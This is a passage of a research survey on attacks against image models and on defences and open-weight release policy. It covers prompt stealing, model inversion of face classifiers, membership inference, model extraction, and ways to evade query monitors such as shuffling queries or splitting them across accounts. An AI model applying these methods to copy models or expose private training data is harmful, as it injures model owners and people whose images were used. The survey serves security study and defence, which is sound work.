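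Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented an attack called Prometheus. It uses an open image generator, the proxy, to test guesses:

1. BLIP, an open captioning model, writes hundreds of captions for the seller's picture. One caption becomes the first draft of the prompt. The attacker takes details such as "during a sunset" from the others, and adds stock style phrases from a collection of existing prompts.
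2. CLIP ranks the phrases by how much each one improves the fit between the draft and the picture.
3. The attacker adds a phrase to the draft and generates an image with the proxy. If the image is more like the seller's picture than the previous one was, the phrase stays. The attacker then tries the next phrase, up to a limit of 200.

The score in step 2 for a phrase m is:

score(m) = cos( T(p + m), I(s) ) − cos( T(p), I(s) )

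Here p is the draft, s is the seller's picture, and T and I are CLIP's lists of numbers for text and images. Scoring the phrase as part of the draft worked better than scoring it alone, because a phrase can match the picture but add nothing new to the draft.

The researchers tested Prometheus on 24 pictures that sellers on real marketplaces had made with Midjourney, DALL·E, Leonardo.ai and Stable Diffusion. They counted a theft as successful if SBERT, a model that compares the meaning of texts, gave the stolen and original prompts a similarity above 0.8. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the proxy, Prometheus succeeded 62.5% of the time. The best competing method, PromptStealer, succeeded 37.5% of the time.

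That gap depends heavily on the 0.8 threshold. The average similarity was 0.799 for Prometheus and 0.781 for PromptStealer, so many prompts must have scored close to 0.8. The figures also seem to vary a lot by chance. The rivals don't use the proxy, so changing it shouldn't affect their scores on the same 24 pictures, but PromptStealer's success rate still ranged from 31.3% to 37.5%. The images are stronger evidence, because those made from Prometheus's prompts were clearly closer to the sellers' pictures by CLIP's measure, and 103 survey respondents rated them the most similar.

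Prometheus has less of an advantage when sellers show several pictures in the same style, as they often do. When the researchers stole a prompt from each of three pictures and had GPT-4o merge the prompts, Prometheus succeeded 79.2% of the time and PromptStealer 75.0%. So an attacker with several samples may gain little from testing guesses on a proxy.

Open weights help here mainly by reducing cost. Testing 200 phrases on a hosted service at 1 to 4 cents per image would cost $2 to $8, about as much as buying the prompt. An attacker could halve that, since Prometheus improved little beyond 100 images, but generating the images on their own GPU costs almost nothing.

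### Evolving a template

In *Vulnerability of Text-to-Image Models to Prompt Template Stealing* (2025), Wu, Mu and colleagues tried to recover a template, a prompt with a gap for the subject. Their attack, EvoStealer, starts with five sample pictures. A vision-language model describes each picture's subject, style and any other notable features. EvoStealer then evolves these descriptions over five generations. The model compares two descriptions, revises what it finds using one of the pictures, and combines the result with other descriptions. Features that the descriptions share survive, while a detail that appears in only one picture, such as a golden sun, should drop out.

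The attacker ranks the candidate templates using:

fitness = 0.5 × (fit between the filled-in template and the sample pictures) + 0.5 × (similarity of a newly generated picture to a sample picture)

Neither part requires the seller's actual prompt. The generated picture comes from DALL·E 3, the hosted service that also made the samples, so the open model in this attack is the vision-language model. Wu and colleagues compared an open one, InternVL2-26B, with GPT-4o on 50 templates. They report the average of five similarity scores, which compare both images and prompts, and ratings from three people on a scale of 1 to 5. These are the results for the subjects in the sample pictures:

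| | Similarity, easy templates | Similarity, hard templates | Human rating, easy | Human rating, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Interrogator (best rival) | 70.9 | 68.5 | 4.02 | 3.66 |
| EvoStealer with InternVL2-26B | 78.2 | 73.3 | 4.32 | 4.17 |
| EvoStealer with GPT-4o | 79.5 | 75.2 | 4.52 | 4.24 |

The open model did nearly as well as GPT-4o. The scores fell by only one or two points on new subjects, which matter more to someone who wants to reuse the style. These scores have no threshold for success, so they can't be compared with the success rates for Prometheus.

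Stealing a template with GPT-4o cost $1.70. If the 34 images cost 4 cents each, they accounted for $1.36 of that, and replacing GPT-4o with an open model would save only about 34 cents. Skipping the image comparison during the search would save more. In a separate test, skipping it lowered the average similarity by 1.3 points.

### Reconstructing faces from a classifier

Model inversion aims to recover what a classifier's training images looked like. The usual target is a face classifier, where each class is a person. An early method adjusted the pixels of an image directly until the classifier recognised the person. Newer attacks search the inputs of a pre-trained generator instead, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains. In simplified form:

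maximise over z: log p_c, where p = V(G(z))

Here G(z) is the generated face, and p_c is the probability that the classifier V gives to person c. Model inversion searches the generator's latent space for the face that makes the classifier most confident, while DiMEx searches a generator's latent space for images that leave the classifier uncertain.

The generator keeps the search among realistic faces. Peng, Han and colleagues found in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) that a classifier's gradients often point largely away from realistic images. Passing the gradients through the generator removes the parts that point away and leaves the changes that produce another plausible face. The standard attack therefore needs the generator's weights and usually the classifier's too, which is much more access than model extraction requires.

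Most of these attacks have used GANs. *DiffMI* (2025) describes one that adjusts the latent codes of a diffusion model, without training a generator for each target. The attack worked on face-recognition systems with and without access to their weights. The paper also reports that people found the faces realistic, but a realistic face may still belong to the wrong person.

Measuring success is difficult for the same reason. Researchers usually train a second classifier on the same people and count how many reconstructions it recognises. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) re-examined 27 attack set-ups and found that many reconstructions counted as successes didn't look like the person. They fooled the second classifier much as an adversarial example made for one model can fool another, so the usual figures overstate how much the attacked model leaks.

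*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the opposite error for a classifier given adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool with small alterations. The usual second classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while one that had also been given adversarial training recognised 90.1% of the same faces. Both papers could be right, since they describe different kinds of classifier, but a published success rate means little without knowing which second classifier was used to measure it.

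A large public generator may have been trained on many photographs of a celebrity, so a good likeness could come less from the classifier than it appears to. Private individuals are better test subjects because the generator is less likely to have been trained on photographs of them.

### Was this picture in the training set?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a developer trained a model on a particular image. Fine-tuned generators are the easiest targets because their owners often start from a public model and train it further on a small private collection, which the model partly memorises.

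Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, exploit a flaw in how diffusion models learn. Training is supposed to end with pure noise, but a trace of the picture remains:

noisiest version = a × image + √(1 − a²) × noise

For Stable Diffusion, a is 0.068, so the image keeps about 7% of its original strength. The model learns to use this trace. The attacker runs the public base model backwards to turn a suspect picture into starting noise that carries the same kind of trace, then gives this noise and the picture's caption to the fine-tuned model. If the output closely resembles the suspect picture, that picture was probably in the training set.

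The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 2,500 photographs from MS-COCO and tested the attack on those and 2,500 others. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training picture above a random other picture, was 90.5%, where guessing would give 50%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other pictures, it found 21.8% of the training pictures. If training pictures are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct finds. Among 10,000 suspects that included 100 training pictures, the attacker would find about 22 of them and wrongly flag 99 others.

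Lian and colleagues also tried making the noise with other public models. They don't name the dataset they used, but the rival attacks' scores nearly match those for a smaller dataset, text-to-image-2M, so the first and last rows below come from that dataset.

| Source of the starting noise | AUC | Training pictures found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (the true base) | 89.2% | 21.6% |
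| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 89.0% | 20.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 88.0% | 19.6% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 76.9% | 8.4% |
| Random noise | 72.8% | 10.5% |

The attacker needs the base model or a close relative of it. With SDXL-Turbo, whose design differs substantially, most of the advantage over random noise disappeared. Captions matter even more than the base model. With BLIP-generated captions, the AUC on MS-COCO fell to 63.5%. The attack also requires an interface that accepts the attacker's own starting noise, which hosted services rarely offer.

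*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (Pang and Wang, 2025) describes a way to test whether a picture was in a target model's training set using only prompts and the target's finished images. The attacker fine-tunes an open generator on a known set of other pictures to make a *shadow model*. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell from the shadow model's outputs whether a picture was in its training set, and applies the classifier to the target's outputs. On targets fine-tuned with 100 face pictures, the AUC was 93% even when the attacker had no original captions and no pictures from the training set. The attack became less successful as the training sets grew.

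On two other datasets, the AUC fell by at most three points when the shadow model was Kandinsky, an open generator with a different design. So the attacker needs a generator they can fine-tune, but which one hardly matters. The attack again depended on good captions. On faces, the AUC dropped to 60% when the attacker didn't first adapt the captioning model to similar pictures.

Artists could use the same method to check whether someone has trained a model on their work. Pang and Wang tried it on seven fine-tuned models from Civitai, a site for sharing such models, and got AUCs of 86% to 91%. However, they compared works in the style each model imitates with unrelated pictures, so their results show that the method can detect imitation of a style, but not that it can identify the particular paintings used for training.

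### Which of these attacks need open weights?

| Attack | Job of the open model | Could a hosted service do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial transfer (Shi and colleagues) | Makes pictures for training the surrogate | Yes |
| DiffAttack | Passes gradients back to a latent code | No |
| EvoStealer | Describes and recombines sample pictures | Yes, with slightly better results |
| Prometheus | Tests up to 200 guesses per prompt | Yes, for about the price of the prompt |
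| Model inversion | Keeps the search among realistic faces | Not through an ordinary prompt |
| Membership inference (Pang and Wang) | Becomes the shadow model | Only if it offers fine-tuning |
| Membership inference (Lian and colleagues) | Turns a picture into starting noise | Not through an ordinary prompt |

The privacy attacks depend on open weights much more than the others do. Model inversion, however, may only need a fairly old face generator, which people can already download. Membership inference also depends on open weights because the targets in these experiments were fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. Without the public model, the attacker would lose a tool, but most of the small private models worth attacking would not exist either.

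## What can the owner of a model do?

Most defences against model extraction date from when attackers sent images that looked wrong, such as random noise, altered photographs or pictures of unrelated things. An attacker with Stable Diffusion can send pictures of dogs to a dog classifier, as an honest customer would. This badly weakens some defences and hardly affects others.

### Giving away less in each answer

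The easiest defence is to return hard labels, meaning only the predicted class and no probabilities. This ruined DFME, whose generator had to learn from the victim's probabilities, but an attacker with a ready-made generator loses much less. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the class-name attack's accuracy by only about seven points.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the same change on Stealix by training surrogates twice on the same generated images, labeled once with the victim's top class and once with its full probabilities. The probabilities gave better copies on all four main datasets. The images could stay the same because the prompt search uses only whether the victim put an image in the wanted class. Hiding the probabilities therefore hurts only the final training. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that returning only the top class slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

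Returning only the predicted class, without probabilities, may hinder adversarial examples more than it hinders copying. *PRADA* (2018) compared the two on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. Probabilities raised the copies' agreement with the victim by at most 3 percentage points. But with 50 real images per class, they raised the share of altered images that produced a chosen wrong answer from 16% to 20% for digits, and from 25% to 35% for traffic signs.

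This defence also hides the model's confidence scores from honest customers. A clinic would want to know whether the model was 99% or 51% confident in a "benign" result, so that it could send doubtful slides to a pathologist.

An owner can instead return altered probabilities while keeping the top class the same. If the model gives a photograph 70% river and 20% highway, the service might report 45% river and 40% pasture. But an attacker can ignore everything except the top class, as *D-ADD* points out, so this defence can't protect the model better than hard labels do. It may also mislead customers who trust the numbers. Smaller alterations would mislead them less, but would also protect the model less.

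### Distances between queries

PRADA tries to recognise an attack from the way a customer's queries relate to each other. It works as follows:

1. For each new image, the server finds the most similar earlier image from the same customer that the model put in the same class, and records the distance between them. To save memory, it keeps only images that are reasonably far from those already stored.
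2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and tests whether the rest follow a bell curve.
3. If they fit too badly, it raises an alarm.

The test in step 2 is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = ( Σ a_i d_(i) )² / Σ ( d_i − mean )²

Here d_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, and the a_i are constants based on what a bell curve would produce. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve well, as honest customers' distances usually do. Older attacks altered images by a fixed amount, which produced many nearly identical distances and a low W.

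Two such attacks on the digit classifier began with 100 real images, then switched to altered ones. PRADA caught them within 20 to 40 queries of the switch, with no false alarms. One attack on the traffic-sign model escaped detection until the researchers made PRADA more sensitive. This setting caused many false alarms for a customer who sent series of photographs taken while approaching a sign, as a car's camera would.

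PRADA is much worse at detecting attackers who send ordinary photographs. The D-ADD paper tested it alongside its own detector, setting each to let through 95% of legitimate queries. The table shows how many of the attacker's queries also got through.

| Classifier under attack | Honest queries | Attacker's queries | PRADA | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 95.5% | 0.03% |
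| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.2% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.2% | 4.8% |
| Flowers | Flowers | Indoor scenes | 17.7% | 0.0% |

In the first row, PRADA did no better than random guessing. Stable Diffusion's pictures of dogs and trucks should be at least as hard for it to detect as CIFAR-100 photographs, since they show the right subjects.

### Comparing an account with the training data

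D-ADD's detector looks at what the images show, as represented by the classifier's internal features. For each class, the owner stores the average features of the training images and how those features vary. The server does the same for each account's most recent queries, 16 or 32 of them in these tests, and computes:

score = Σ (share of recent queries in class c) × d_c

d_c = |m − n|² + tr[ A + B − 2(AB)^½ ]

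For class c, m and A are the mean and covariance of the training images' features, and n and B are those of the account's queries. The first part of d_c grows when the queries' features have a different mean from the training images' features, and the second part grows when they vary differently. The full version first moves each query's features towards the classes it resembles, to allow for honest customers whose cameras differ from those behind the training images. When the score is too high, the service returns a random label.

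The impressive figures in the table come from attackers who sent images of the wrong subjects. The method assumes that honest queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's queries do, and attackers with good generators try to make this false. In the Stealix experiments, prompts with higher consistency produced images whose average features were closer to those of the victim's training data, so a more successful attack may be harder to detect. However, images generated from one prompt tend to look alike, and the second part of d_c might detect this. Finding out which effect is stronger would require a test with diffusion images.

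D-ADD's defense against attackers who mix in innocent-looking images also depends on those images being scarce. Suppose an account escapes detection as long as at least one query in ten looks innocent. An attacker with ten real photographs, the number Stealix starts with for a ten-class victim, could get only 100 queries through, because the server could notice repeated photographs. An attacker whose generator makes convincing images could avoid this limit by producing new ones.

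Random labels could seriously harm honest customers. At the setting used in the table, one honest query in twenty would get one. An owner can choose a more lenient setting, but any customer with unusual images is still at risk. Customers may never notice that a label is random, so they may not know to complain, as they could if their accounts were blocked.

### Agreement among models and drift across queries

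Thesia and Suthar proposed a defence against their own attack, DiMEx, which searches Stable Diffusion's latent space for images that leave the victim uncertain. They call it the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble. Its first part uses several small models, each trained on part of the owner's data:

agreement(x) = (number of small models that give x the same class as the main model) / N

N is the number of small models. If too few of them agree, the service flags the query, because an image chosen to lie near the main model's decision boundary is expected to make the small models disagree.

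The second part looks for a steady direction in successive queries. Writing h_t for the main model's internal features of query t, the server computes:

v_t = h_t − h_(t−1)

drift = average of cos( v_t, v_(t+1) ) over the recent queries

An attacker who keeps moving towards a boundary should take successive steps in similar directions, which gives a positive drift. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

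| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost by honest users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% | 45.1 ms |
| Agreement only | 55.4% | 0.8% | 13.8 ms |
| Drift only | 41.2% | 0.5% | 12.9 ms |
| Both | 21.6% | 1.4% | 14.2 ms |

The paper does not define attack success. Attack success can't simply be the agreement reported for DiMEx on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 queries, which was 83.1% with hard labels and 88.5% with soft ones. Thesia and Suthar tested the defence only against DiMEx, so the table doesn't show how well the defence would work against class-name prompts or Stealix.

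Thesia and Suthar say that honest traffic gives a drift near 0, but they report no measurement, and their formula should give an average of about −0.5 for unrelated queries. When a query has unusual features, the steps to and from it point in roughly opposite directions. If σ² is the total variance of the features, the dot product of two successive steps averages −σ² and the squared length of each step averages 2σ², so the cosine is about −0.5.

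A lower figure for honest traffic would make a steadily moving attacker stand out more. But DiMEx sends its queries in clouds, each made by adding independent random changes to one latent code. Successive images within a cloud are unrelated apart from their common centre, so their drift should also be about −0.5, and it is hard to see how this check more than halved the attack's success. Perhaps Thesia and Suthar measured drift between successive search points instead, although a real server couldn't identify those queries.

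Both checks could also cause problems for honest customers. Photographs taken while approaching a road sign may well drift steadily in one direction, and the images the small models disagree on are likely to be the difficult ones for which customers most need an answer.

### Prepared images and many accounts

In the class-name attacks, the attacker can avoid the drift check by generating every image before the first query and sending them in random order, which leaves no trajectory to find. An attacker using Stealix has to wait for answers between generations of prompts, but one generation for ten classes contains 1,000 images, and the attacker could shuffle those too. The agreement check doesn't depend on order, but an ordinary picture of a dog will probably get the same answer from all of the models.

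Evading PRADA from a single account takes more work. Its inventors estimated that an attacker would have to add three to ten useless queries for each useful one. One attack on the digit classifier, with 1,600 useful queries, needed 14,274 useless ones. Suitable images for these were also hard to find, and random noise didn't work. Still, at Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, all 15,874 would cost about $8.

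Using more accounts is easier, and the PRADA paper acknowledges that enough of them would defeat the method. PRADA doesn't test a customer's queries until it has recorded more than 100 distances for that customer, so an attacker could split the 5,000 queries of a typical attack evenly among 50 accounts without being tested. D-ADD needs fewer queries, but to avoid false alarms it fills each new account's window with training images, which makes the first few queries look more innocent. American developers have alleged distillation campaigns that used thousands of accounts.

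Owners can make accounts harder to open by checking identities or payment details, and they can look for accounts that share an internet address. These measures work equally well whatever the images look like. They also slow sign-up for honest customers and require them to give up some privacy.

### Recognising a copy afterwards

If an attack succeeds, the owner may want to prove that a competitor's model is a copy. One way is to plant a *watermark*, a secret pattern of unusual answers. For example, the owner might train a classifier to label any truck with a small yellow square in one corner as a cat, then check whether the suspect model does the same.

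An attacker who sends generated trucks without yellow squares never sees the odd answers that the squares trigger, so the copy may not learn them. Realistic images probably make little difference here, because any query without the secret pattern has the same effect. Thesia and Suthar note that extraction often removes fragile watermarks, and they describe some newer ones that tie the hidden task to the main one so that a copy picks up both. Responding to a secret pattern is also a deliberate flaw in the model that honest customers use, and anyone who discovers the pattern can exploit it.

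A *fingerprint* doesn't change the model, so it doesn't affect honest customers. The owner finds inputs on which the model gives characteristic answers, often mistakes, and checks whether the suspect model gives the same ones. But surrogates reproduce a victim's correct answers better than its errors, so a copy may not repeat many of those errors. The owner also has to show that unrelated models don't make the same mistakes.

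Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, offer a test that needs no preparation by the owner. (They are not the Shi, Zhang and colleagues who developed the class-name attack.) The investigator needs the suspect model's weights and the ability to query each model it might have come from. For classifiers, the test has three steps:

1. The investigator trains an image generator to make pictures that the suspect classifies confidently. The pictures must also produce internal activations like those recorded in the suspect during its training.
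2. The investigator sends the pictures to the suspect and to every candidate teacher.
3. The candidate whose answers are closest to the suspect's is named as the teacher.

One of the scores used in step 3 is:

score = average of 1 / ( KL( suspect's answer, candidate's answer ) + ε )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. An alternative score compares the answers for all the pictures at once.

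On CIFAR-10, the four candidates had different architectures but were all trained on the same dataset, so the test had to find differences between similar models. The researchers report accuracy gains of 59.6% on CIFAR-10, 71.2% on ImageNet and 20.0% for image generators over the best earlier methods.

The multiple-choice version always returns one of the listed teachers, even if the suspect was trained independently or its real teacher isn't on the list. Accusing someone of copying requires the yes-or-no version, which compares the score with a threshold. The students in these experiments were trained with standard distillation methods, which use more information than a hard label, so a copy trained on hard labels may carry a weaker trace of its teacher.

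This test does not affect honest customers, but it requires access to the suspect model's weights, so it cannot check a stolen classifier that a competitor keeps on a private server. In principle, an owner could use it on models whose developers publish the weights, including several of the laboratories accused of distilling Claude, but the experiments did not include language models.

### Shared randomness in language models

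For language models, Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring, output filtering and access control among the defences. Monitoring works less well against an attacker who uses many accounts. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, try to make the extra accounts less useful.

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question in different ways. The random choices come from a seed, which is normally new for every request. Under Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling, or LADS, the service chooses the seed as follows:

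1. It sorts the question into one of many secret groups according to its meaning.
2. It counts how many questions this account has asked in that group, including the new one.
3. It computes the seed from the group and the count, using a secret function.

An account never gets the same seed twice, so its answers are as good and as varied as before. But if 50 accounts each ask their first question about the same theorem, they all get the same seed and probably very similar answers, so a distiller who collects all 50 answers learns little more than they would from one.

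The guarantee concerns the gap between a student's average loss on the collected answers and its loss on new ones. For K accounts with T queries each, the upper limit on this gap shrinks in proportion to:

ordinary sampling: 1 / √(KT)

LADS with identical questions: 1 / √T

LADS with questions in N groups: 1 / √(NT), plus an error that depends on how much questions within a group differ

When 50 accounts send identical questions, the limit is about seven times higher than under ordinary sampling. If the questions differ, the theorem predicts a large effect only when N is much smaller than K. A distiller who covers many topics can easily have more groups than accounts.

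In the experiments, the teacher was a large Qwen model. It wrote nine rephrasings of each question and answered all ten versions. The experiments imitated imperfect sorting by giving versions in the same group the same seed 70% of the time.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary answers | LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
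| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students still got between 56% and 81% of the improvement that ordinary answers gave them. (The paper's text describes a larger effect on GSM8K, but the accuracies in its own table don't support it.)

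Diao and colleagues also tried LADS on an image generator that a distiller was copying through 50 accounts. They scored the student's images with FID, which measures how far they are from real images, so lower is better. With perfect sorting and fully shared noise, FID rose from 8.5 to 29.8. When only 70% of the noise was shared and 70% of the requests were sorted correctly, it rose only to 9.2. There were about 250 groups but only 50 accounts, so the theorem doesn't explain the large rise under perfect conditions.

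The language experiments favour the defence because they assume that the distiller asks each question ten times in different words. A distiller who instead asked ten times as many different questions would encounter far fewer shared seeds. A distiller could also give each account its own subject, such as geometry in one and algebra in another. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating similar questions in one account would weaken the defence, but they consider the secret groups difficult to reverse-engineer. A rough division by subject would probably avoid most of the overlap without reverse-engineering the groups.

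A customer with one account loses nothing. Researchers who evaluate a model through many accounts would get less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues suggest giving them separate access without shared seeds. LADS can't protect an ordinary image classifier, because a classifier makes no random choices when it answers.

Other methods change the answers themselves. One, by Savani and colleagues, steers the model towards words that make a student trained on them worse, but this also lowers the quality of answers somewhat for everyone. Most text watermarks alter the model's choice of words so that certain patterns become slightly more common. Sander and colleagues found that a student trained on watermarked text keeps a detectable trace of the watermark, even when only a small part of its training text was watermarked. This trace could help to prove distillation, but watermarking doesn't prevent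 it.

### Could marks in generated images expose an attacker?

Some image generators hide a mark in every picture so that software can later recognise the picture as generated. The owner of a classifier could check incoming queries for these marks. Unlike PRADA or D-ADD, this check would not depend on a picture looking unusual.

However, someone who runs an open generator controls whether it adds a mark. The original Stable Diffusion code added one in a separate step after generating each picture, and a user could delete that step. A mark built into the generator's weights is harder to remove, but an attacker can retrain the relevant part or use an older generator. A hosted service can mark every picture before the customer receives it, so this defence would work better against attackers who buy their images.

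Resizing might destroy the mark anyway. Shrinking a picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 32 by 32, the size a CIFAR-10 classifier uses, leaves one pixel for every 256. None of the extraction experiments described here tested whether a mark survives resizing.

A mark also shows only that a picture is generated, and honest customers send generated pictures too. A website's content filter has to work on them, and a designer might want to sort a folder of them. Blocking every marked picture would make the service useless to these customers. It would be more reasonable for the owner to examine accounts that send thousands of marked pictures and little else.

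## Should this risk count in decisions to release weights?

When a developer publishes an image generator's weights, anyone can use them to help copy a classifier. Whether this should affect the developer's decision depends on how much easier the release makes copying. Releasing another general image generator would probably make little difference at present, because attackers can already download older ones that seem to work about as well. The answer is less clear for generators of specialised images, such as microscope slides.

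### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open weights by their *marginal risk*. The idea comes down to a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm otherwise

Harm that would happen anyway appears in both terms and cancels out. A language model that recites facts about a dangerous virus, for example, adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts. To estimate the difference, an analyst works through six steps:

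1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons but not model extraction, and found that six of the studies were incomplete. In their own preliminary assessments of two threats, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use open models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone can fine-tune an open generator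 on photographs of a particular person and share the result.

### Applying the test to extraction

The most obvious threat is a competitor who copies a classifier to avoid paying for it. The owner loses business, but the competitor gains some of it, and customers may get a cheaper service. The loss to society would come later, if companies stopped paying experts to label images because rivals could easily copy the results.

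*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* notes that a copy can also help attackers recover training data or make adversarial examples. The victims might then be patients whose scans the owner trained on, or users of a website whose content filter fails. An analysis should assess these threats separately, because they don't all require an equally accurate copy.

The risk predates open image generators. Researchers copied simple models on commercial services in 2016 and image classifiers by 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion was released. No attacker is known to have used generated images to copy a company's image classifier, so estimates of the current risk come from experiments. The existing defences, such as hiding the model's probabilities and monitoring accounts, are the same whether the attacker downloads a generator or pays for a hosted one.

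What a new open generator adds depends on what the attacker would otherwise have used:

| The attacker's alternative | What a new open image generator adds |
|---|---|
| A generator trained from scratch | A much better copy when queries are scarce |
| Public photographs | A better copy when no suitable collection exists |
| A hosted image service | Cheaper images, more control, and no record of the images at another company |
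| An older open generator | Nothing that anyone has measured |

The first two rows describe what Stable Diffusion added in 2022, which is also what most published experiments measure. The last row applies to a developer deciding today whether to release another general generator. The best available evidence for that decision is a comparison by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, which found that pictures from newer generators made worse training data than those from Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the same holds for extraction, the marginal risk of one more release is close to zero. It might not hold for an attacker who writes detailed prompts, and nobody has tested that.

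A tissue generator could add more, perhaps as much as 14 percentage points, which was the gap between real tissue images and Stable Diffusion's pictures in the attack on the PCAM classifier. The true figure is probably lower, because attackers can already download some real slides.

A classifier's owner can download the same generator an attacker would use, attack the classifier with it before selling access, and see how good the copy is. Stopping the spread of general generators isn't realistic, since many can run on a phone or laptop, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

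The biggest uncertainty is about future releases. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases in risk can add up even if each one looks acceptable. If ten successive generators each made the best copy two points more accurate, each release would seem minor, but together they would add 20 points. A developer should therefore compare a new generator with both last month's and one from several years ago.

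According to Kapoor and colleagues, the test also gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, or against what the public loses if the developer keeps the weights private.

### The case for holding weights back

A developer who delays releasing weights can still publish them later, but a release can't be undone, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep them and pass them on even if sites such as Hugging Face delete the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight risks.

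The cost also falls on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a generator of retina photographs has a 2% chance of causing $10 million in losses to companies that sell retina classifiers, for an expected loss of $200,000. If a $20,000 test would catch half of such cases before release, it would save $100,000 on average. But the savings would go to the classifier companies, so the developer has little reason to pay for the test unless somebody insists.

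Such a test would take little computing time compared with training the generator. A Stealix attack takes about six hours on one GPU. Attacking ten classifiers three times each with the new generator, and three times each with an old one, would take about 360 GPU-hours. The model card for Stable Diffusion 1 lists 150,000 GPU-hours for training, so the test would have added about 0.24% to the computing time.

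Tse and colleagues add that a release reaches everyone at once, from ordinary users to well-funded teams, and that skilled users can adapt a model and publish the result for others. If one team fine-tuned a generator on private tissue slides and posted it online, later attackers would not have to find their own slides to extract a model.

These arguments are most convincing for the first good generator in a specialised field. The release of Stable Diffusion was the irreversible step for general image generators. While that model remains available, holding back a new one for this reason alone would protect almost nobody.

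### The case for continuing to publish

Most research on the safety of open weights concerns safeguards that users can remove, such as a language model's training to refuse requests about weapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that defenses for open-weight models are less well studied than those for closed models. Better defenses would do little to prevent extraction, because safeguards wouldn't block an attacker's request for 5,000 pictures of rivers.

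Keeping the weights private wouldn't solve this problem, because a hosted image service would struggle to tell an attacker's requests from an honest customer's. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with searches for software vulnerabilities, where the company running a closed model may not be able to tell a criminal from a security team.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. People elsewhere must send their data abroad or use models small enough to run on their own machines. A hospital might want a downloaded generator to make extra training images without sending patients' scans to a foreign company.

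Gomes also argues that restricting open models can push their users to places that nobody monitors. His evidence concerns smuggled chips and employees who use forbidden chatbots, so it has little direct bearing on image generators. But if developers stopped publishing new generators, attackers could keep using old ones.

Openness has also helped defenders. Researchers used downloaded models to develop Stealix and the other diffusion-based attacks, and without those models the owners of classifiers would know much less about their exposure. Bengio and colleagues say that a wider group of testers makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find harmful flaws.

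This case has two weaknesses. The prompts are harmless, so content filters can't stop the attack, but the attack may still do harm. And the argument that attackers already have substitutes doesn't apply to a generator that draws something no public model or dataset can supply.

### The case for leaving it to the owners

The owner of a classifier decides what information each answer includes, what a query costs and who may open an account, and earns money from every query, including the attacker's. It often makes sense to give responsibility for preventing a harm to whoever can do so most easily. An owner can stop returning probabilities with a small change to the service, whereas the developer of a generator would have to withhold it from everyone.

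Zhuang and colleagues seem to share this view. They warn that pre-trained generators may pose a greater risk than people have recognised, but they conclude by calling for "stronger defenses" and don't propose limits on release.

The advice from NSA, CISA and FBI on language models also assigns the work of defense to the companies whose models are under attack. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions that produce far more traffic than one customer should. They also tell companies to share intelligence with cloud platforms and resellers, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers carries the same risk to honest customers as D-ADD's random labels.

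For general image generators, it seems right to leave model owners responsible for protecting their models. Limits on these generators wouldn't protect anyone, since an attacker could use an older generator or public photographs. Relying on owners is still hard on people who can't protect themselves. Patients whose scans are in a training set can't control how the classifier answers queries, and a small company may not be able to afford much monitoring.

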